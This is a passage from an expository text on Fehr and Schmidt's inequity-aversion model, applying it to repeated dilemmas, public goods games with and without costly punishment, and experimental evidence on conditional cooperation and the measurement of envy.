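*Inequity aversion and limited foresight in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* is more favourable to the model. It reanalyses 12 experiments and finds three stable types of player: defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. There were fewer defectors when the discount factor was higher. Players seemed to look only a little way ahead, and the values they placed on different situations were compatible with inequity aversion. The conclusions may differ partly because Dreber and colleagues compared the utility of complete strategies, while the reanalysis allowed for players who do not consider the whole future.

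### Pretending to dislike inequality

People seldom know a stranger's β, and a selfish person can take advantage of this. Suppose Anna and Ben play the dollar game twice. Ben knows that Anna has an α of 1 and a β of 0.6. Anna thinks Ben probably has a high β too, but he may be selfish.

If Ben is selfish and keeps in the first round while Anna gives, he earns $3, reveals his type and gets $1 in the second round, for a total of $4. If he gives instead, he earns $2 and Anna learns nothing about him. She will give again in the second round if she thought from the start that he was at least 83 per cent likely to be averse to inequality. Ben can then keep and earn another $3, for a total of $5.

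Duffy and Muñoz-García call this a "backstabbing" equilibrium. They find that for some payoffs even the victim does better than if both players had known each other's preferences, because the pretence produces cooperation in the early rounds. Anna does not do better here, since she ends up with the same $2 she would have had if both had kept twice, but is $3 behind the other player.

Inequity aversion could explain why cooperation often collapses just before the end of a series of rounds. In an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, 86 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first of ten rounds and more than half were still doing so until the sixth, but almost nobody cooperated in the tenth. Kreps and his colleagues had already explained such a pattern by supposing that some players might be conditional cooperators. Inequity aversion gives people another reason to be conditional cooperators,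 since a person with a high β will cooperate as long as they are confident that their partner will.

Inequity aversion may also explain why the resilient cooperators in Mao and colleagues' experiment kept cooperating in the last round. The threshold for β in that game is again 1/3. A randomly chosen partner would not have been likely enough to cooperate, since only about 40 per cent of the players were resilient. But most of the others had learned to defect before the tenth round, so a partner who had cooperated in the first nine was much more likely to be resilient.

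### What the function leaves out

The function is linear, so the tenth dollar of a lead bothers a person as much as the first. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that this makes its predictions too extreme. When someone divides a sum of money with a passive stranger, the function predicts that they will give half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. In an experiment by Robert Forsythe and his colleagues, about 60 per cent of people gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that the dislike of being ahead may grow faster as the lead gets larger. A person would then give money until the remaining lead no longer bothered them enough to give more.

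A harder problem is deciding whom people compare themselves with and what they compare. Fehr and Schmidt assume that participants in an experiment compare themselves with everyone else in their game and regard equal earnings as fair. This is reasonable for strangers who enter a laboratory as equals and get their roles at random. Outside the laboratory, the right comparison is often unclear. Truman Bewley found that workers in firms without unions compared their pay only with that of colleagues, while there is evidence that teachers' unions look at wages in other school districts.

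The choice can change the prediction. Suppose the two students in the dollar game also count the money in their pockets, and one has ten dollars more than the other. The poorer student will be behind whatever either of them does. Keeping brings that student more money and narrows the gap, so they will always keep, however high their β. The richer student will always be ahead, and giving narrows the gap by three dollars at a cost of one. If that student's β is at least 1/3, they will give even to a partner who keeps. Neither student is now a conditional cooperator, although their preferences haven't changed.

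Finally, the function describes what people want but not how they learn what to expect. Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain the stable patterns that emerge after people have played a game several times, and they say that a model based only on equilibrium cannot explain how play reaches them. This gap is serious in an Assurance game, where two students with identical preferences may end up giving or keeping depending on what happened in the first few rounds.

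## Why guilt alone seldom sustains contributions in groups

In the dollar game, a student who feels enough guilt gives if the partner gives. In a larger group, the same student may face both generous and selfish partners. Contributing then reduces the student's lead over the generous ones but leaves the student further behind the selfish ones. Fehr and Schmidt show in Proposition 4 of their 1999 paper that in the linear public goods game, a few selfish members, and often just one, can stop everyone from contributing.

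### Who never contributes

A contributor gets back a from each token, so contributing it costs 1 − a. Everyone receives the same return from the public good, so the token also moves the contributor down by exactly one token relative to each of the others. At best, the contributor was ahead of all of them, and the smaller lead is worth β. Contributing can therefore be worthwhile only if β is greater than 1 − a, or

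a + β > 1.

A person whose a + β is below 1 contributes nothing, whatever the others do. The threshold for β is therefore 1/3 in the dollar game, where the marginal return a is 2/3. It rises to 0.6 when the return is 0.4 and falls to 0.25 when the return is 0.75.

### How many free riders a group can bear

Let k be the number of people in a group of n whose a + β is below 1. Suppose everyone else contributes the same amount, and one of these contributors considers giving a token less. She would save 1 − a. She would also get ahead of the n − k − 1 other contributors, which costs her β(n − k − 1)/(n − 1) in guilt, and catch up a little with the k free riders, which relieves her envy by αk/(n − 1). She will keep contributing if the guilt is larger than the two gains together:

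β(n − k − 1)/(n − 1) > 1 − a + αk/(n − 1).

This simplifies to

k/(n − 1) < (a + β − 1)/(α + β).

If the condition holds for all the remaining players, they can sustain any common level of contribution, up to everything they have. Contributing nothing is still an equilibrium too. A higher α makes the condition harder to meet, because a contributor who hates being exploited is quicker to stop. (When members can punish free riders, envy has the opposite effect.)

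Because α is at least as large as β, and β is below 1, the right-hand side is always less than a/2. So if k is greater than a(n − 1)/2, nobody contributes, however strong the guilt. The proof also rules out equilibria in which people contribute different amounts. In such an equilibrium, the person giving the smallest positive amount would earn less than every free rider, and guilt about giving less than the other contributors would not be strong enough to stop that person from giving nothing.

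In a group of four people with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.5, the limit on selfish members is 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75, so one is enough to end all contributions. If the other three contribute everything, they get 30 tokens each and the free rider gets 50. A contributor with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6 then has a utility of 30 − 20/3, or about 23. If she withdrew, she would get 40 tokens, the same as the free rider and 20 more than each of the two remaining contributors, for a utility of 40 − 0.6 × 40/3 = 32. Without the free rider, she would prefer to contribute, because her utility would be 40 if she contributed and 38 if she withdrew.

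Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, few groups of four would avoid having such a member. They assume that 40 per cent of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or less. They based these numbers on a bargaining game in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. The chance that four randomly chosen people all have a β above 0.5 is therefore 0.4⁴, or 2.56 per cent. Even those groups will not necessarily cooperate, because each member must also expect the others to contribute.

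Larger groups can tolerate a free rider if the return is high enough. Suppose nine people with a β of 0.6 share a group with one selfish person, and a is 0.75. The free rider's share of each contributor's fellow members, k/(n − 1), is 1/9, or 0.11. If the nine have an α of 1, the limit is 0.35/1.6 = 0.22, so contributions can survive. With an α of 4, the limit falls to 0.35/4.6 = 0.08, which is below 0.11, so contributions cannot survive.

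Mixing the two kinds of contributor produces a chain reaction. Suppose eight of the nine have an α of 1 and the ninth has an α of 4. The eight would contribute alongside one free rider, but the ninth will not. Once the ninth stops, each of the eight faces two people who give nothing. Those two make up two ninths of the other members, or 0.222, which is just above their limit of 0.219, so the eight stop as well.

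Cooperation in a large group can survive one free rider, but this does not make large groups more likely to cooperate, because they usually contain several. If 40 per cent of people have an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, and the rest never contribute, only about 0.2 per cent of randomly formed groups of ten have fewer than two free riders.

### What people give in the last round

Fehr and Schmidt compared this prediction with the choices that 1,042 subjects, in groups of 4 to 16, made in the final period of repeated public goods experiments. By then the subjects knew the game well and had no later rounds to influence. Overall, 73 per cent contributed nothing, and the share ranged from 54 to 89 per cent across the experiments.

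This fits the model, but it is also close to what pure selfishness predicts. The effect of the marginal return is better evidence for the model. Selfish people should ignore the return as long as it is below 1, but in experiments by Mark Isaac and James Walker, 83 per cent gave nothing when it was 0.3 and only 57 per cent when it was 0.75. The model predicts a change in this direction because a higher return makes it easier for guilt to outweigh the cost of contributing.

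The size of the effect is harder to explain. At a return of 0.75, people with a β of 0.25 are exactly at the threshold for contributing. Fehr and Schmidt put 30 per cent of people in this category. Even if all of them were willing to contribute, 70 per cent of people would be willing overall, and only 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, of four-person groups could sustain contributions. Yet 43 per cent of Isaac and Walker's subjects gave something. Fehr and Schmidt point out that in many experiments a fair number of people give almost nothing, and suggest that much of the remaining giving may be due to randomness in people's choices, which they left for later research.

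The model also does not explain why people give so much at the start. Nothing about the game changes between the first round and the last, so an equilibrium with no contributions in round ten is also an equilibrium in round one. People may misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn to free ride. But James Andreoni found that contributions recovered when he restarted the game, which should not happen if people had simply learned that free riding pays. Alternatively, many people may be willing to contribute if others do, but start out too optimistic about others and are then disappointed.

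### Measuring conditional cooperation

To test this, experimenters need to know how much each person would give at every level of giving by the others. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured this with money at stake. They had 44 students in Zurich play the four-person game once, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. Each student chose an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die then selected one member of each group to contribute according to the table, while the other three made their ordinary contributions.

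Any line in the table could therefore cost the student real money. Nobody could hope to influence a later round, and a selfish student would have entered 21 zeros. The students fell into these groups:

| Pattern in the table | Number of students |
|---|---|
| Gave more when the others gave more | 22 |
| Gave nothing at any level | 13 |
| Gave more up to about half the endowment, then less | 6 |
| Other | 3 |

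Half the students were conditional cooperators, but only four of them exactly matched the average contribution of the others. Most gave somewhat less, and only about 12 per cent of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the average.

The broad pattern has held up well. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled more than 7,000 observations from 17 replications. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed positive amount regardless of what others did. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) cite a survey in which 38.8 per cent of participants matched the others' average exactly or almost exactly.

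### Why contributions fall

If people always give a little less than they expect from others, contributions should keep falling. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) tested this by having 140 people fill in a table of what they would give at each level of contribution by others, and play ten ordinary rounds. They reshuffled the groups after every round, so there was little reason to build a reputation, and paid people a small amount for correctly guessing what the others would give. Half the sessions began with the table and half with the ten rounds, and the order made no significant difference to the tables. Watching cooperation decline had apparently not changed what people were willing to give in return for a given contribution.

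This time, 55 per cent were conditional cooperators, 23 per cent were free riders, 12 per cent gave more up to a point and then less, and 10 per cent fitted no pattern. Contributions began at about 8 tokens and declined in all six sessions.

People gradually revised their expectations of what others would give. Each new guess was roughly a weighted average of their last guess (weight 0.57) and what the others had given (weight 0.42). This alone would not have caused a decline, since contributions stayed near 8 tokens when Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who updated this way but gave exactly what they expected others to give. Contributions fell at about the observed rate once the simulated players responded to their expectations as the real ones had.

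Contributions would have declined even without free riders. On average, the tables implied a contribution of about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 times what the others gave. If everyone follows that rule and expects the others to repeat their last contribution, 8 tokens become 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1, and eventually about 1.7. The real decline was slower because people revised their expectations more slowly. It also continued in the last few rounds, when contributions from identical average players would have levelled off, so differences between people mattered towards the end.

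In the ten rounds, especially the early ones, people gave more than their tables implied for the contributions they expected from others. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some were trying to encourage others to contribute, even though they would mostly be playing with different people in the next round. Fehr and Schmidt's function does not include this motive.

### How much of this is dislike of inequality

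Inequity aversion is only one possible reason for conditional cooperation. If the other three members of the Zurich game all give the same amount, Fehr and Schmidt's linear function allows only two responses. A person with a β above 0.6 matches that amount exactly, and a person with a β below 0.6 gives nothing. Only 17 of the first 44 students filled in their tables in one of these two ways.

However, the others usually give different amounts. Suppose they give 4, 8 and 12 tokens. A person with a β above 0.6 will give up to 4. A fifth token would reduce the person's lead over two of the others but put them behind the third, for a net benefit of (2β − α)/3. Because α is at least as large as β, this benefit is less than 1/3, while the token costs 0.6. So the person gives 4, although the average is 8. In this game, someone who dislikes inequality never gives more than the least generous of the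 others.

The students saw only the average, so those who disliked inequality had a reason to give less than that in case one of the others was giving very little. The apparent selfish bias may therefore be partly a fear of being exploited. That fear doesn't explain low contributions when the average is 20, because all three others must then have given nearly everything. A person with a high β should match them, but the students who reduced their contributions as the average rose above 10 did the opposite.

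Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, tried to measure the role of inequity aversion directly. Their 191 subjects in Prague each had 10 tokens, with a return of 0.75, and filled in four versions of the table. The versions differed in what the average in the table meant:

| How the others' contributions came about | Average in the table | Extra tokens given per extra token in the average |
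|---|---|---|
| The others chose them | The others' contributions | 0.495 |
| People outside the group chose them | The others' contributions | 0.492 |
| A computer drew them at random | The others' contributions | 0.440 |
| A computer drew them at random | Three unrelated random numbers | 0.322 |

In the third version, nobody had chosen to be kind or mean, so subjects had nothing to reciprocate and no human example to follow, but they could still tell from the average whether they would end up ahead of the others. In the fourth, the average gave them no useful information. The difference between these two versions, 0.118, is therefore an estimate of the effect of inequity aversion, and it accounts for about a quarter of the conditional cooperation in the standard version. Following other people's example accounts for about a tenth, and reciprocity for almost nothing.

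The remaining two thirds are a problem for every theory, since a response to irrelevant numbers suggests confusion or a tendency to drift towards any number on the screen. The share of conditional cooperators in a standard experiment therefore also overstates the share of people who dislike inequality. The breakdown assumes that the effects of the separate causes add together, and might look different in games with other payoffs.

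People respond to payoffs roughly as a theory of social preferences predicts. Baader, Gächter and colleagues found that more people returned a first mover's cooperation when defecting gained them less and harmed the first mover more. Fehr and Schmidt's function predicts both effects, but the pattern also fits models in which people choose partly at random and make larger mistakes less often than smaller ones. Under either explanation, the same person may be a conditional cooperator in one game and a free rider in another.

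### Unequal returns

So far, everyone in the group has had the same endowment and return. Fehr and Schmidt predicted that cooperation would be harder to sustain if the public good were worth more to some people than to others, because full contribution would no longer produce equal payoffs.

Suppose Anna and Ben have 10 tokens each. Anna gets 0.9 from every token in the public good and Ben gets 0.5. If both contribute everything, Anna ends up with 18 and Ben with 10, which is no more than he started with. Ben will not agree to this, however much he dislikes inequality. If Anna contributes everything and Ben's β is above 0.36, he will contribute about 4.3 tokens, which leaves each of them with about 12.9. Anna will contribute everything under this arrangement if her β is at least 1/6. Their total is then 25.7 instead of 28, so the preference for equality supports some cooperation but prevents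 the outcome with the largest total. If Anna's advantage were larger, more of the potential gain would be lost.

Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) list six experimental studies in which groups reached the efficient outcome less often when members valued the public good differently. This agrees with the prediction, but selfish people might also find it harder to agree on who should contribute.

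### Unequal endowments

People can also differ in how much they have and in how much their contributions achieve. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied repeated games in which each player's contribution is multiplied by that player's productivity and the result is divided equally. They first asked when selfish players could sustain full contributions through grim trigger. With two players, player i has no reason to defect if

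δ × rⱼeⱼ/2 ≥ (1 − rᵢ/2) × eᵢ,

where e is a player's endowment and r is their productivity. The left side is what i stands to lose when j stops contributing, and the right side is what i gains now by keeping everything.

Their experiment had five versions, in which one player had either the same endowment as the other or three times as much. The condition gives these thresholds for δ, here the chance of another round:

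| Version | Endowments | Productivities | Smallest δ for full contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 1 and 1 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 3 and 1 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivities | 1 and 1 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Richer player more productive | 3 and 1 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Richer player less productive | 3 and 1 | 1.3 and 1.9 | None |

The poorer player has little to threaten the richer one with. This matters less if the richer player is also more productive, because that player then loses very little by contributing. If the richer player is less productive, the threat is too weak at any δ. Some inequality can therefore help cooperation when players already differ in productivity, but giving one player nearly everything always prevents cooperation.

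Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online to play in pairs for at least 20 rounds. Pairs contributed much more when the more productive player was richer than when the less productive player was. Making the more productive player richer also produced the largest joint gain of the five versions of the game.

Guilt would favour the same arrangement. The players share the public good equally, so the richer player's lead is the difference between the amounts they keep. Giving a token narrows this lead by one and lowers the richer player's payoff by 0.05 if they are the more productive player, or by 0.35 if they are the less productive one. A richer player with a β above 0.35 should therefore keep giving in both cases until they have no more left than the other player, even if the other gives nothing.

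Many of the richer players did not do this. When they were more productive, most matched the share of the endowment that the poorer player gave, contributing everything if the poorer player did. But when they were less productive, they often matched only the number of tokens, which preserved their initial lead. Either their β was below 0.35, or they felt entitled to their larger endowment and did not consider equal earnings the fair outcome.

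## How envy makes punishment credible

In the public goods games discussed so far, a contributor who resented a free rider could respond only by contributing less, which also hurt the other contributors. In many experiments, players can instead target the free rider through costly punishment. After everyone has contributed, they see who gave what, and each can pay to reduce another player's payoff. This usually raises contributions, and Fehr and Schmidt show that players' dislike of earning less than others could explain why.

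### Why selfish players never punish

Suppose the punisher pays c tokens for each token deducted from someone else, with c between 0 and 1. In the earlier four-person game with a return of 0.4, a deduction of 13 tokens would make free riding unprofitable, and it would cost the punisher only 2.6 tokens if c were 0.2. But players can punish only after contributions have been made, so the punisher would spend the 2.6 tokens and gain nothing. A selfish player therefore never punishes, whatever they threatened beforehand.

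Players who know that everyone is selfish will foresee that nobody will punish, so they will contribute nothing, just as they would without a punishment stage. Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't change this. Nobody punishes in the last round, so nobody contributes in it, and by backward induction the same is true of every earlier round.

Punishment in the public goods game is a pure loss to whoever carries it out, but selfish players can have a reason to punish in other games. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) mentions a model by David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen in which ostracising a defector is in the players' own interest, so the threat of ostracism keeps selfish players cooperating until the last round of a finite prisoner's dilemma.

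### How one enforcer can discipline a group

Fehr and Schmidt's Proposition 5 describes a group in which n′ members are "conditionally cooperative enforcers" and the rest are completely selfish. An enforcer's a + β must be at least 1, so that she is willing to contribute if everyone else does. She must also be envious enough to punish at the price c:

c < α/[(n − 1)(1 + α) − (n′ − 1)(α + β)].

If all the enforcers meet both conditions, the group can sustain any common contribution g, up to the whole endowment. When a selfish player contributes a smaller amount gᵢ, each enforcer deducts

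(g − gᵢ)/(n′ − c)

tokens from that player. This is exactly enough to eliminate the free rider's lead over the enforcers. The lead is g − gᵢ at first, and it shrinks by n′ − c whenever every enforcer deducts one more token, because the free rider loses n′ tokens and each enforcer loses c.

With a single enforcer, a g of 20 and a c of 0.2, the enforcer deducts 20/0.8 = 25 tokens from someone who contributes nothing, and pays 5 tokens to do so:

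| | Everyone contributes | One player keeps everything | After punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | 32 | 44 | 19 |
| Enforcer | 32 | 24 | 19 |
| Each of the other two | 32 | 24 | 24 |

The free rider ends up with 13 fewer tokens than if he had contributed. If he expects this, he contributes, and the enforcer never has to spend anything.

A deduction of 13 tokens would have been enough to deter him. The enforcer deducts 25 because she wants to stop being behind, rather than to deter him. Her utility function is linear, so if the first token is worth deducting, so is every other token until their payoffs are equal.

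To see where the condition on c comes from, suppose an enforcer with an α of 4 considers deducting one token less. She would save 0.2 tokens. She would also be 0.2 tokens less far behind each of the two contributors who do not punish, which is worth 4 × 2 × 0.2/3, or 0.53. But the free rider would now be 0.8 tokens ahead of her, a loss of 4 × 0.8/3, or 1.07. This exceeds her total gain of 0.73, so she punishes in full. With an α of 1, the gain would be 0.33 and the loss only 0.27, so she would not punish at all.

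Enforcers find it easier to punish together. For a group of four and a β of 0.6, the condition requires c to be below these values:

| Number of enforcers | α = 1 | α = 4 | Tokens each deducts if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 7.1 |

When others also punish, an enforcer has fewer non-punishers to envy and would feel guilty about leaving the expense to her fellow enforcers. Contributors who do not punish still end up better off than those who do, so the second-order dilemma remains. An enforcer pays to punish anyway because she minds being behind the free rider more than being behind these contributors.

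### Envy changes sides

Envy makes cooperation more fragile when people cannot punish. In the earlier group of ten, one very envious contributor stopped contributing, which led the rest to stop too. If people can punish, that same contributor is the most useful member of the group, because a free rider has good reason to believe that she will punish him.

Fehr and Schmidt estimate how much difference this makes. They assume that 10 per cent of people have an α of 4 and 30 per cent have an α of 1, and that all of these people have a β of 0.6. At a c of 0.2, a group of four then needs at least one person with an α of 4 or at least two with an α of 1. A randomly chosen group lacks them with probability

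0.6⁴ + 4 × 0.3 × 0.6³ = 0.39,

so 61 per cent of groups can sustain full contribution. Without punishment, only 2.6 per cent could.

This figure is sensitive to the cost of punishment. If c rose from 0.2 to 0.3, a lone enforcer with an α of 4 would no longer punish, and only about 20 per cent of groups would qualify. Group size matters too, because the function averages envy over everyone else in the group. In a group of ten with a c of 0.2, even people with an α of 4 would punish only if there were at least seven of them. Fehr and Schmidt conjecture that a moderate change in group size would not affect cooperation, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very envious. By their own numbers, that would not offset an increase from four to ten.

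Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium. If players expect the others to keep their tokens, they keep their own, because a lone contributor would lose money and end up behind the rest. Nobody then falls behind, and there is nobody to punish. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players will settle on full contribution, since it gives everyone the same payoff and the group the largest total. This is plausible for a group that has time to converge on that outcome, but less so for strangers.

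### Punishment in the laboratory

Fehr and Schmidt's discussion uses data from Fehr and Gächter's experiments, in which 112 students took part in Zurich in early 1996. The students played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. They played ten periods with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. Each punishment point reduced the recipient's payoff for that period by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher one token and ten points against the same person cost 30, but most punishment was mild enough for Fehr and Schmidt to treat c as roughly 0.2.

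In some sessions, the same four people stayed together. In others, the computer reshuffled 24 people every period, which left less than a 0.05 per cent chance of meeting the same three again in the next one. Average contributions, in tokens, were:

| | All periods, no punishment | All periods, punishment | Last period, no punishment | Last period, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
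| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of the students contributed everything in the last period with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same students contributed nothing in the last period without it. In the sessions that introduced punishment after ten periods, the mere possibility of it made contributions jump in the eleventh, before anyone had had a chance to punish.

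The further someone's contribution fell below the others' average, the more heavily the students punished them. In fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others received 6.8 punishment points on average and so lost about two thirds of that period's payoff. Low contributors who were punished gave more in the next period in 89 per cent of cases in fixed groups and 78 per cent in reshuffled groups.

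These results are hard to reconcile with pure selfishness, especially in the reshuffled groups, where a punisher had almost no chance of benefiting from the free rider's better behaviour. Punishers might still have hoped to start a wave of punishment that would eventually help them. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* tested this by not letting people learn about punishment until later, which should have weakened that hope, but people punished slightly more.

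The results only partly fit Proposition 5. Full contribution became the standard in fixed groups, as Fehr and Schmidt expected, but the reshuffled groups never settled on a common level. Their most common contribution in the last period was 15 tokens, which only 14 per cent of students chose. In the equilibrium, the threat of punishment is enough and nobody has to punish, but students in the reshuffled groups punished low contributors 368 times. This may be because people who don't know one another's preferences have to see a threat carried out before they believe it.

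*Altruistic punishment increases cooperation* (2002) reports another experiment by Fehr and Gächter, in which nobody met the same person twice. Players in groups of four could give up one unit of money to take three from someone else. Cooperation again rose from trial to trial with punishment and fell without it. This result is harder for the model to explain, because the cost of taking one unit, c, was 1/3. At that cost, a lone enforcer in a group of four would never punish, however envious she was. If the return was 0.4, as before, only about 20 per cent of groups would have met Fehr and Schmidt's conditions. Either more people are very envious than Fehr and Schmidt assumed, or punishers also have other motives.

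People also paid to punish one another in a 1992 commons experiment by Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner. Fehr and Gächter point out that those groups stayed together for an unknown number of periods and their members could build reputations, so even selfish players had reasons to cooperate and to punish. That makes the experiment more like village life, but less useful for isolating why people punish.

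### Paying now to benefit later

Carrying out a threat reduces the group's earnings in that round. In the example with one enforcer, the group's total falls from 116 tokens to 86 when she punishes, only 6 more than if nobody had contributed. If the free rider contributes from then on, the group gains 12 tokens in each later round and recovers the 30 it lost within three rounds. If the other contributors would otherwise have stopped contributing altogether, the gain is 48 tokens a round, and one round is enough. Punishment therefore resembles a social fence, with an immediate loss and a later benefit that everyone shares.

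Fehr and Gächter's groups followed this pattern. At first, the students earned less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth period onwards, but reshuffled groups did so only in the last two periods. By the final period, earnings with punishment were about 20 per cent higher in fixed groups and 10 per cent higher in reshuffled ones. Students who had usually contributed nothing when they could not be punished earned less with punishment over the ten periods, by 16 per cent in fixed groups and 24 per cent in reshuffled ones.

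Several other experiments of about this length found that punishment lowered earnings overall. According to the press release *The benefits of punishment (2008)*, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected that these experiments had been too short. They compared games of 10 and 50 periods in groups that stayed together. Bryner reports in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that players in the 50-period games earned much more with punishment than without it. They also contributed more and had less need to punish. Gächter's explanation was that "punishment just works as a threat" once free riders know that there are punishers around.

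This is close to what Proposition 5 describes, but the groups needed some time and money to get there, and it broke down in the closing periods. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes players trying their luck or punishing with impunity at that point. Gächter argues that such a deadline does not reflect real interactions very well.

The result is also hard to extend to dilemmas that unfold over time. In the laboratory, everyone gets a new endowment each period, however much they lost in the one before. But fishers who sink a cheat's boat will also have less fish to share next season. Groups punish most heavily at the start, so where people have to live and invest out of past earnings, the early losses could grow large enough to cancel the later gains.

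### Punishing the people who contribute

The benefits also depend on people punishing free riders rather than contributors. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game in cities around the world and found that whom players punished varied greatly. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that players in groups from Saudi Arabia, Greece and Oman were as likely to punish generous members as free riders. Contributions in these groups did not fall, but they never reached the levels of groups that punished only free riders. By the tenth round, players in Athens and Riyadh were contributing only about a third of what they had. Players in Boston, the most generous, earned more than two and a half times as much as those in Muscat, the least generous.

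Inequity aversion cannot explain why free riders punish contributors. Punishing a contributor costs a free rider money and, because he is already ahead, widens a gap that he is supposed to dislike. Even a free rider who enjoys being ahead, and so has a negative β, would have to enjoy it a great deal for punishment to be worthwhile. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that in a group of four, β would have to be −0.75 or lower if c is 0.2, and −3 or lower if c is 0.5.

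Revenge is a more likely motive. In Herrmann and his colleagues' experiment, the players who had received the most punishment were also more likely to punish contributors. Some of Fehr and Gächter's students punished above-average contributors too. A questionnaire suggested that some had made mistakes or wanted to earn more than the others. It also suggested that some free riders punished contributors because they expected contributors to punish them at the same time, while other students were retaliating for punishment in the previous period. Those who retaliated had to guess whom to punish, because the computer did not reveal who had punished them and listed the other players in a new random order each period.

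Retaliation should be a greater threat where people can see who punished them. In Fehr and Schmidt's equilibrium, a free rider has no reason to strike back, since the punishment leaves him level with the enforcer. But punishing costs more for an enforcer who expects revenge anyway. The lone enforcer with an α of 4, for example, pays 5 tokens to deduct 25. She would no longer punish the free rider if she expected him to take back more than about 7 per cent of what he lost, or just under 2 tokens.

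Even punishment aimed at low contributors can be harmful if contributions are useless. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports an experiment in which contributing did not benefit the group. In one version, players gave an average of 5.6 units a round when they could punish and 1.6 when they could not. In another, the averages were 3.4 and 0.7. As in other experiments, high contributors did most of the punishing and low contributors received most of it. Envy could produce this result, because someone who keeps 20 tokens is 20 tokens ahead of someone who gives 20, whether or not the contribution benefits the group.

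### When punishment is worth its cost

Most experiments change one feature of the game at a time, so it is hard to tell how often punishment is worthwhile. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features at once, including group size (2 to 20 people), length (1 to 30 rounds) and the price of punishment. The study recruited 7,100 people online and covered 360 conditions, arranged in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish.

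The researchers measured earnings on a scale from 0, if nobody contributes, to 1, if everyone contributes everything. The four-person group with one free rider scores 0.75 if the enforcer does nothing and 0.13 if she punishes him. In the first set of games, which covered as many conditions as possible, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment but lowered the earnings score from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second set, which repeated each of 20 new pairs of conditions 8 to 12 times, punishment raised contributions from 74 to 82 per cent. The earnings score fell from 0.72 to 0.68, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

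The averages combine very different results. In the second set, punishment reduced the score from 0.72 to 0.40 in one game and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Whether players could talk in a chat window was about three times as important for predicting the outcome as any other feature, and punishment worked better when they could. Talking may help a group agree on what it expects of its members and avoid punishing the same person too often.

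Longer games made punishment more beneficial only if the players could communicate. This qualifies Gächter, Renner and Sefton's result but does not contradict it, since none of these games lasted 50 rounds. The advantage of a longer game was also smaller when players could see one another's earnings. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that seeing free riders profit may discourage contributors from enforcing the norm, or that the information may make retaliation easier. Their experiment could not establish which explanation is correct.

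Experience with such games is apparently a poor guide to how these features combine. The researchers asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results of the second set. Neither group's average forecast was much better than assuming the same result for every game, and none of the 553 people predicted as well as a statistical model fitted to the first set. MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) reports that there are more than 2,500 papers on punishment in these games. In the same article, Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns against applying even the new findings directly to vaccination or recycling.

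Fehr and Schmidt predicted less cooperation when punishment costs the punisher more (a higher c), and their condition implies that a small increase in c can make an enforcer unwilling to punish. The most awkward finding for them is that, in Alsobay and colleagues' data, the amount a punisher could deduct per coin spent was the least useful feature for predicting earnings. This doesn't refute the prediction, because cheaper punishment could raise contributions and still leave earnings unchanged if people punished more. Alsobay and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistical model may have missed a real pattern.

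The price of punishing did seem to matter in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, which followed contributions over successive "generations" of players. When punishing cost 1 cent, contributions stayed high. At 2 cents they fell at first but recovered after three or four generations, and at 5 cents they had dropped to a fairly low level after nine generations.

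## Measuring inequity aversion

The number of groups that can sustain contributions, with or without punishment, depends on how many people have a high α or β. Researchers infer α and β from choices in which people give up money to change the gap between their own payoff and someone else's. They can then check whether the same values predict behavior in other games.

### Envy from rejected offers

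Researchers usually measure α with the ultimatum game, in which a responder can accept a proposer's division of a fixed sum or reject it and leave both with nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount. According to Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 survey, however, responders reject offers below 20 per cent of the sum about half the time, and most proposers offer between 40 and 50 per cent. Higher stakes do not change this much. In an Indonesian experiment with a sum worth three months' income, 57 per cent of offers were still in that range.

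Suppose the total is 1 and the proposer offers a share s of less than one half. A responder who accepts is behind by 1 − 2s and has a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, for a utility of zero. The responder therefore accepts if

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

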